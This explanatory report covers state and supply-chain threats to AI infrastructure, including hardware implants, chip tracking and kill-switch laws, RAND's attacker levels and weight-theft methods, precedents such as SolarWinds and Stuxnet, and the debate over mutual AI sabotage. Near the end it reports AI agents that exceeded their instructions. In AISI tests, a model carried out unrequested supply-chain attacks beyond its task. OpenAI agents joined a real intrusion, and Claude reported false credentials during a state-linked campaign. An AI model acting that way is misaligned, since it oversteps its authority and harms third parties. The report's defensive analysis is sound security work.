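States can also pose as suppliers. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had issued to its members exploded in Lebanon. News organisations traced the devices to front companies for Israeli intelligence, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. Hezbollah's inspections had evidently missed the explosives.

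Ordinary fraud gets past buyers too. A 2012 investigation by the US Senate Armed Services Committee found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Counterfeiters want to make money, not to spy, but a buyer who can't recognise a fake part would probably also miss a sabotaged one.

When hardware arrives, a buyer can check its seals and serial numbers, and compare the firmware with the manufacturer's hashes. Attestation makes the firmware check harder to evade, but it doesn't detect a part that someone added to the board without changing any firmware.

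### The disputed story of the Supermicro boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny chips on Supermicro server boards at subcontractors' factories. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and cited 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware.

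Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021. But nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, which is a serious gap because the story describes physical objects that many companies had. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security and later reviewed Eclypsium's network-card attack for CNN, had explained to Bloomberg how such implants could work in theory. He said afterwards that the published account didn't make sense to him, partly because altering firmware would have been easier.

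Small hardware implants can work, and they are cheap to make. In 2019 the researcher Monta Elkins soldered a $2 chip onto a Cisco firewall, with equipment that cost less than $200, and used the chip to take control of the device. But the claim that China put thousands of such implants into American servers remains unproven.

### China's questions about the H20

A manufacturer could also build in a way to disable its own chips, openly or in secret. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for supporting documents and noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. Yicai Global's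 *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* reports that the regulator also cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology had "matured".

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoor for remote access or control, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025). Its security chief, Reber, also wrote in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

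The regulator never published technical evidence. Nvidia's denial is hard to verify for the same reason that hardware trojans are hard to find, and outsiders know too little about the chips to confirm or refute it. For example, Gu and colleagues found undocumented control registers in the H100, but complex chips normally have these, and they don't indicate a kill switch.

China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Within two weeks, officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national-security work, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

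Manufacturers in other industries have disabled products remotely. In 2022, after Russian troops took John Deere farm machinery from a Ukrainian dealer, someone locked the machines remotely. In Poland, researchers reported in 2023 that trains made by Newag contained code that stopped them from running after a stay at certain competitors' workshops, which the code recognised by their coordinates. Newag denied putting it there. A chip company could also use software to disable its products, because it signs the firmware that its GPUs accept and could release an update that stops them. The operator would still have to install the update, and could test it on one machine first.

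### Location checks on exported chips

The US proposals that alarmed China are mainly about smuggling. US rules bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that authorities believe billions of dollars' worth have reached China anyway. The non-profit C4ADS identified $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs moving along regional routes, and linked $4.6 billion of purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is under investigation and denies wrongdoing.

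Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exporters to have some way of verifying that chips haven't been diverted. Its supporters argue, as does the bill text (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), that knowing where chips end up could also let the government loosen export controls and approve larger shipments to more countries.

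In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a lighter version that didn't force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, gives the Commerce Department one year to issue a final rule. It accepts periodic inspections, signed declarations by trusted companies that still control the chips, and location checks by network signal. It exempts chips inside the United States and doesn't require changes to the hardware.

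Eastland, quoting unnamed sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed early in December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, and the final wording could differ from Huizenga's version.

Nvidia moved ahead of the law on 30 November 2026, when it said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. This open-source program runs on the customer's server and sends data from the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software can read data but not give commands, and that it also checks signed attestations on the two newest generations of chip.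 It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or what happens to companies that refuse.

### How a chip can prove where it is

To check a chip's location by network signal, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer.

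Suppose a buyer claims that a chip is in Singapore when it is really in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. The signal would need at least 45 milliseconds for the round trip, and a landmark in Singapore would detect the delay. False claims are harder to detect near a border. Hanoi is only about 300 kilometres from the Chinese city of Nanning, which adds three milliseconds, and a slow network can easily add as much to a reply from a chip that really is in Hanoi.

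The location check also fails if someone extracts the chip's key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with an Intel server's key. Any computer in Singapore could then use the key to respond in place of the chip in Beijing. Even a correct location doesn't reveal who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet without moving them, which is why the Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

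In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's engineers had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The engineers put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment, but its decision to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least a software version of tracking is practical.

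### Does a security feature become a weakness?

Critics fear that attackers could exploit a chip feature meant to catch smugglers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a flaw in the feature could expose the location of chips in military and other sensitive systems, or let an attacker disable the chips. Nvidia argues similarly and calls kill switches single points of failure. Both cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year later, a researcher at AT&T found a design flaw in the access mechanism, and hardly anyone bought the chip.

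The objection is much stronger against remote disabling than against location checks. Under a 2024 RAND proposal that the Center describes, chips would stop working at full capacity unless their owners kept renewing a digital licence. If an attacker stole the key for issuing licences, or a government ordered the company to stop issuing them, every chip that depended on the scheme could fail. A chip that only signs a random number doesn't give an attacker that power. But the signing feature adds code that must answer messages from outside, and such code has often contained flaws.

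A central register may be the more immediate danger. Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip it covers. An intruder who copied that record would know where many of the world's AI data centres are. The service that collects Fleet Intelligence data poses the same risk on a smaller scale.

In Huizenga's version of the bill, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause doesn't ban such mechanisms, and the next lines preserve the department's other powers over exports. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The bill does tell officials to study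 whether each mechanism could introduce new vulnerabilities, and to give priority to reducing such risks in any later requirements.

Nvidia's position has also shifted. In August 2025 it contrasted hardware controls, which it considered dangerous, with "optional software features, controlled by the user". Fleet Intelligence is still software and can't turn off a GPU, but it is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds.

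### What the US demands for its own systems

The US government wants protection from the kind of control that China suspects in the H20. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US personnel depend on. Agencies must do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

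The memorandum is about what suppliers are able to do, not what they intend, so a supplier's promise to behave well shouldn't be enough. The memorandum defines the AI technology stack to include chips, servers and cloud services as well as models. Read strictly, the rule is hard to meet, because a company that runs a model in its own data centre can always switch it off, and one that sends automatic updates can always change it. To comply, an agency would need its own copy of the model on machines it controls, and would have to approve each update.

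The memorandum allows "other means", presumably because a contract can deter a supplier but not a foreign intelligence service. It separately orders tests of AI systems and a set of basic security practices within 120 days. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

### The claimed thefts from Nvidia

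A supplier's internal documents would help someone attack its products. On 18 November 2026, a ransomware group called The Gentlemen listed Nvidia as a victim and started a ten-day countdown. Nvidia said it was investigating an incident that may have affected a partner company, but had found no sign of an effect on its own systems, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia gets a 10-day 'ransomware' countdown* (2026). The group then published screenshots of what it said were specifications for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI hardware.

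On 3 December another group, INC Ransom, claimed to have taken 650 gigabytes of Nvidia's data. The group says this includes board designs, along with firmware and debugging material for server boards and their baseboard management controllers (BMCs), according to Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers*. A Cybernews researcher who examined the 25 sample screenshots found references to Ingrasys, a company that builds servers for Nvidia, which would fit a leak from a supplier.

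Neither theft has been confirmed. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) reports that the second group may have repackaged the first group's files. It also repeats Nvidia's statement that the company found no breach, but that statement was about the November claim.

If the files are genuine, they would make it easier to find flaws in the firmware. Nvidia's researchers broke into AMI's BMC firmware without such help, and debugging notes would give an attacker a head start. The files alone wouldn't let anyone install altered firmware, because that usually needs a signing key, and INC Ransom's published list doesn't include one. But signing material has leaked before. After the Lapsus$ group broke into Nvidia in 2022, criminals used two stolen Nvidia certificates, both expired, to make malware look like Nvidia software.

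### When the chip factories stop

A supplier can also cause harm by failing to deliver. On 3 August 2018 a computer virus spread through TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which are among the most advanced in the world, and stopped production. Staff had connected a new machine without scanning its software first. TSMC had about 80% of the affected equipment working again within two days, but estimated that the delays would cost 3% of the quarter's revenue. It found no sign of a deliberate attack and no loss of confidential information.

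An earthquake in Taiwan in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million), mostly in ruined wafers, but its factory buildings survived and production recovered within days. A war or blockade would be far worse because engineers, spare parts and chemicals might not reach the island for months. TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but a factory abroad is only a partial substitute if its chips have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

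Losing a factory wouldn't stop the AI systems already running. Operators would keep using their existing GPUs, but they would run short of replacements as those GPUs failed, and they would postpone new data centres. Stocks of finished chips would reduce the shortage, though companies hold few because each generation loses value quickly. Older GPUs may be the nearest thing to a reserve, since operators could keep them in service for longer.

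### Power and cooling

A power failure takes effect much faster. A data centre normally has batteries that last for minutes, until diesel generators start, and enough fuel to run the generators for a day or more. Cooling is often more vulnerable. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can produce about 120 kilowatts of heat. If its cooling loop held 100 litres of water that kept circulating but could no longer shed that heat, the water would warm by 30 degrees in under two minutes. The chips slow down or switch off when they get too hot, so the likely result is an outage rather than a fire.

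In August 2023 a lightning storm in Sydney caused a brief voltage dip at a Microsoft data centre. The site never fully lost power, but the dip shut off cooling units. According to Microsoft's review, the night team of three was too small to restart them all in time, so staff had to shut down servers to protect them from the heat. An attacker who gained access to the cooling controls might cause the same kind of outage without accessing any servers.

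Those controls are often on a network so that staff can watch and adjust them remotely. In March 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of Energy warned that attackers were getting into internet-connected backup power supplies, often because the owners had kept the factory passwords. They did not report that anyone had cut the power to a data centre this way. But according to the US government's report on the December 2015 attack in Ukraine, the hackers who cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers also used the remote controls of the power companies' backup supplies to disrupt the response.

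Data centres can in turn disturb the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused a series of voltage dips, and data centres with a combined demand of about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own backup power almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, found that grid operators had to act to stop the voltage from rising too high. Protection settings that are sensible for one data centre can therefore cause voltage problems on the grid when many data centres use them.

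Amazon reported that drones struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and that a strike near another in Bahrain also caused damage. The buildings lost power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Amazon divides its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails, but this attack impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

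A distant data centre can protect data only if the data has already been copied there. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 public systems. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup elsewhere. A company that keeps all its checkpoints in the building where it trains a model runs the same risk.

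An operator can restore a chatbot quickly if it has spare GPUs and a copy of the weights in another region. A large training run is harder to move because few other sites have tens of thousands of closely connected GPUs idle. Repairs to the electrical supply can take the longest. A 2024 report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, put the wait for a large transformer at 80 to 210 weeks, so an operator without a spare could lose a site for years.

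## What could a state do with these weaknesses?

A state could use these weaknesses to steal a model's weights, change its answers, delay its training, read its users' prompts, or keep hidden access for a later crisis. Nobody has publicly shown a state hacking a leading AI model for any of these purposes. The concern comes from what states have done to other targets and what experts think they could do to AI companies.

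### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, ranks attacks by operational capacity (OC), a measure of the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
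| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or one insider | $1 million | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | The strongest states, for their top priorities |

The levels describe operations, not countries. The strongest states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, according to the levels' definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses. A company that isn't among a state's top few targets may therefore face only OC4 operations from that state.

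Attackers at the top two levels can draw on a state's legal powers and its ability to intercept communications. Those at OC5 also have expertise years ahead of public research, and access that the state has built up over decades.

States often have a stock of zero-days, which are undisclosed software flaws with no fix. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, says China can get them easily. Its rules require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report flaws to the government, which he says passes them to its hackers. A state can also break into the systems researchers use to report flaws to manufacturers.

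States can also recruit insiders. Nevo imagines a company that gives 50 employees access to its weights and is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is about 64%.

A state can also put pressure on suppliers, or send people into a building. This is easiest at home, where it can order a company to cooperate. RAND's estimates mostly assume a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect themselves from the intelligence service of the country they are in.

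Finally, states can spend years preparing an attack. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the project's trust before adding the backdoor. Many experts suspect a state was responsible, but nobody has publicly established who it was.

### How firm are RAND's estimates?

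RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal a model's weights, and found real-world examples of most of them. The list also includes some that most of the experts who commented thought were likely to emerge, and a few that several experts said states had already used in secret.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six from national security agencies. With their help, it scored each method at each level from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and 5 means more than 80%. The table gives some of these scores.

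| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising code that the company builds on | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using a side channel | 1 | 2 | 3 |
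| Breaking into protected hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Nine of RAND's 38 attack methods score 1 for every attacker below OC4 and higher for states, although RAND counts eight in its text. They include side-channel attacks and getting an agent hired.

The scores are expert judgements, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely about physical access, suppliers and human spies. They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels, so the scores for states are the least certain.

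RAND counted any method that brought the attacker closer to the weights, and assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security, so a high score doesn't mean that a state would probably get the weights. If a theft took three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole operation would succeed about 51% of the time. But a state that could make three separate attempts at those odds would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

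RAND thinks its scores may be too low, partly because national security experts said that most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores also cover only theft, so they are little help in judging how easily a state could sabotage a training run or alter a model's answers.

### What states have done so far

The best precedent for a state attack through a supplier is the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019. Attackers added a backdoor to updates for SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. Nevo says the attackers then chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and controlled each intrusion by hand. They went undetected for about 14 months. The attribution is unusually strong because the US and British governments formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence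 service.

North Korean hackers have targeted open-source packages. In 2025 the security company Sonatype attributed 234 malicious packages on npm and PyPI to Lazarus, a North Korean state group. In March 2026 attackers took over a maintainer's account and published malicious versions of axios, a very popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. Google and Microsoft attributed this attack to North Korean groups. One of the malicious versions ran in a system that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or altered its software.

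Companies make these attributions by comparing malware and servers with those in earlier cases, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. North Korea's hackers are often after money, and nothing public suggests that they wanted OpenAI's models. No one has publicly attributed either of the LiteLLM attacks to a state.

Other operations had aims that could apply to AI. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted responsibility. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at about 25 organisations, including the US State Department.

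In February 2024, US agencies reported that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure companies for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt those companies in a conflict, which China denies. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, cites a US intelligence warning that China would consider such attacks to hinder the deployment of American forces.

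### August 2026: the QScan and QTRouter networks

A state can send its attack traffic through other people's machines to hide its role. On 26 August 2026, the US government seized internet domains used by QScan and QTRouter, two tools that it says a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY built. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) identifies a company in Nanjing as the group's employer and lists victims including NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate, but names no AI developers among them.

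The hacking tool QScan infected internet-connected devices around the world. Another tool, QTRouter, combined these devices with rented servers and commercial relay services, so an attack on an American target could appear to come from a device near it. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that hackers had used the tools since 2018, mainly for China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The victims included power and telecoms companies, which AI data centres depend on.

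The evidence for China's role is detailed, but it comes from court documents and has not been tested at trial. The seizure was effective because both tools needed the domains to work, as Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network* (2026) explains. The effect may not last, since US authorities had already disabled networks used by Volt Typhoon in 2023 and by another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, in 2024. An AI company also can't rely on blocking Chinese addresses, or even a fixed list of suspicious ones. The relays keep changing, according to a consultancy's digest of the case on Mondaq.

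### The engineer who took Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole confidential files about the systems that Google uses to train AI. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors said he began uploading them to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The indictment's figure was more than 1,000 files (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*), but at the trial prosecutors put it at more than 500 (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

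During this period, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said that while he was there promoting it, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts.

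In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is good evidence that one employee can take valuable AI secrets without exploiting any flaw in a chip or a server. The only court to consider whether the theft was a state operation found the proof insufficient, so the case isn't evidence of one.

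### What has no public precedent

No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading model's weights, secretly changed a deployed model's answers, sabotaged a training run, or used Rowhammer or a memory interposer against an AI system. RAND knew of at least one leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two, but these were leaks from Meta and Mistral, not state thefts. Mondaq's digest found no reports of anyone using GPUThor.

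The drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Emirates come closest to an exception, but those data centres served many kinds of customers, and nothing public shows that AI was the target.

### Five aims compared

The table's estimates of the risk of discovery are rough judgements based on how much each operation would have to change or move. The precedents are the nearest documented cases, and most did not involve AI.

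| Aim | Access needed | Nearest precedent | Risk of discovery | Can the owner undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal weights | Permission to read them, and a way to send out a very large file | Ding's thefts from Google, which involved no weights and no proven state role | Moderate, mostly during copying | No, because the thief keeps a copy |
| Alter outputs unnoticed | Ability to change the weights or code of the running model | Eclypsium's laboratory attack through a network card | Low for rare, narrow changes | Mostly, by reloading a clean model, but not decisions already based on false answers |
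| Delay training | Control of the machines, checkpoints, power or cooling | Stuxnet | Low for occasional faults, high for constant ones | Usually, but not the lost time |
| Read prompts | The gateway, the inference server or a powerful key | The 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's cloud | Low, because reading changes nothing | No |
| Hold access for a crisis | A hidden foothold in firmware, network equipment or an administrator's account | Volt Typhoon | Low while unused, but it grows over time | Yes, if the owner finds every foothold |

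Stealing weights is hard to hide because the files are large. Sending two terabytes over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second takes almost two days. An operator that limits and watches outgoing traffic has a good chance of catching this, but a thief with a faster connection or a bribed technician carrying a drive may avoid such a long transfer.

A state could easily delay a training run briefly, but would struggle to delay it for long in secret. If a spy caused one extra crash a day and each set training back by half an hour, a 90-day run would finish less than two days late. The crashes would look like the ordinary failures of a large run. To delay the run by months, the spy would have to cause constant failures, which engineers would investigate, or destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

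Altering a model's answers helps an attacker only if somebody important relies on them, and the attacker has to repeat the work when the company releases a new model. Reading prompts may be more attractive to an intelligence agency because officials and engineers type their plans into chatbots every day, and the agency can use a copy of those conversations immediately.

Unlike the other aims, hidden access has no immediate effect. A state could use it later to steal weights or stop a data centre. But software updates, replaced servers and changed passwords can all remove that access, so the state has to keep checking that it still works, and each check could expose it.

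### Would a stolen password be enough?

Some security experts regard exotic hardware attacks as a distraction, because an attacker can buy a password or recruit an employee. The record mostly supports them. Ding used his ordinary access, and the thieves who attacked LiteLLM and the AI platforms in 2026 relied on stolen keys. RAND gives exposed credentials a score of 5 at both state levels, compared with 2 and 3 for breaking into protected hardware.

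The newer RAND study reaches a similar conclusion about algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered social engineering and using exposed credentials feasible even for amateurs, but rated tampering with hardware supplies as much harder for attackers at the two lowest levels. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give away secrets in casual conversation. If a technique takes two minutes to explain, a spy can learn it this way without access to a server.

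Weights are different because no one can memorise them, and the company can keep them behind systems that never let an employee copy the whole file. If a company does this well, a thief gets less from a stolen password and has more reason to attack a lower layer, especially to steal the encryption key that protects the weights. A side channel that leaks a kilobyte per second would take 63 years to leak a two-terabyte model, but it could leak a 32-byte key almost instantly.

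Hardware attacks can also give a state longer-lasting access than a stolen password, since an implant in a BMC may survive the clean-up after a break-in. This makes lower layers better suited to keeping access in reserve for a crisis. An attacker can combine the two by using a stolen password to reach the BMC.

Most organisations should therefore fix their passwords and permissions before they worry about interposers. Those fixes aren't enough for the few companies that a state might target at OC5. The NSA's interception of network equipment in transit shows that states will tamper with hardware when they have a good opportunity.

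### Would states sabotage each other's AI projects?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one country were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, others would sabotage the project rather than let it succeed. They might fear permanent domination, or a disaster if the project's makers lost control of the AI.

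The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb a data centre. Because each side would expect this response, neither would bid for dominance. The paper treats Stuxnet as a precedent for such sabotage.

One criticism is that the threat may not stay credible. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper that favours cooperation over a race, points out that leading AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on missile strikes alone, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. A state may be able to interrupt a training run quite easily, but this doesn't fully answer the criticism, because regular checkpoints mean that a covert attack often causes only a short delay.

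The need for secrecy also makes these attacks harder to use as a deterrent. A threat deters only if the rival believes it, and the most convincing proof is to reveal how the attack would work. But if a state reveals the access it would use for Stuxnet-style sabotage, the rival can remove that access. Nuclear missiles have less of this problem, because a country can display them without making them useless.

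*Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from advanced AI, looks for changes that would make MAIM work as deterrence. It discusses an earlier proposal under which countries would agree to limit AI and destroy data centres that broke the limits. That proposal assumes that outsiders can recognise a dangerous stage of progress and stop it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI, and MAIM depends on a similar assumption. Rivals may not see a breakthrough in time if it comes from a better algorithm rather than a huge new data centre.

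*the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses game theory to argue that MAIM would produce an arms race. It assigns a potentially infinite payoff to the country that wins, which makes racing better than cooperating whatever the risk. This conclusion relies largely on the payoff being infinite. If winning is worth 100 points, being sabotaged loses 20 and cooperating gains 10, racing is better only when the chance of sabotage is below 75%. With finite stakes, deterrence can work if sabotage is likely enough, so the outcome depends on how reliably states could carry it out.

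Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to the critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the impulse to sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that the right measures could make it more stable. This is a reasonable defence of the prediction that states would consider sabotage, but it doesn't establish that the threat would stop a determined rival.

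### How AI changes the cost of an attack

Sophisticated hacking has always needed experts, who are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) lists this shortage as one of three limits on what states have achieved, along with the difficulty of predicting an attack's effects and the complications of secrecy rules. Of the three, Sulmeyer expects AI to ease the shortage most.

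On RAND's scale, an ordinary state operation (OC4) uses about 100 person-years of work, while a criminal group of ten people working for six months provides five. If AI multiplied each person's output by 20, the group could roughly match the state operation's labour. It still wouldn't have the state's legal powers, intercepted communications or agents inside a supplier. States could also use AI to attack more targets at once with their existing staff.

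In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group got into only a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, though Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. The account comes from Anthropic alone, so outsiders can't easily verify the attribution or the percentage.

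The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved much less human direction. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. No state was behind it, but a state could run agents in the same way. The agents weren't especially stealthy. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, while the SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden for 14 months.

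The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs on a simulated network, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task. The Next Web reports a figure of 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on how often the models exceeded their instructions as well as how capable they were, so a model told to attack might succeed more often. But real networks have defenders, which a simulation may not reproduce well.

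The filters apply only while the developer controls the model. A state that stole the weights could run the model without the filters and use it to look for flaws in other companies' systems, which could make later attacks easier.

Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, but how much this helps depends on how quickly they can install the fixes. A company may be able to replace a faulty package within hours, but firmware fixes usually take much longer to reach servers, as the slow response to Moore's AI-assisted search for BMC flaws showed.

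## How would one assess an AI system's exposure?

An assessor starts with the harm the owner most wants to prevent and works back to the people and machines that could cause it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), finds no established standards or best practices specifically for AI data centres. Assessors therefore have to adapt general security practice and use newer guidance on AI where it exists.

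A sensible order is to define the harm, choose an attacker, list the system's components, find out who can change each one, look for shared points of failure, test, rank the results, fix the worst, and repeat.

### Deciding what must not happen

Suppose a hospital group uses a downloaded model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and runs it on four GPU servers that it owns in a shared data centre. One useful security requirement is that nobody may change the weights so that the model marks urgent messages as routine. An assessor can check this by tracing every way of changing the weights, whereas "the system must be secure" is too vague to test. The hospital group might also require that no outsider can read the messages, and that staff can take over the sorting within an hour if the servers fail.

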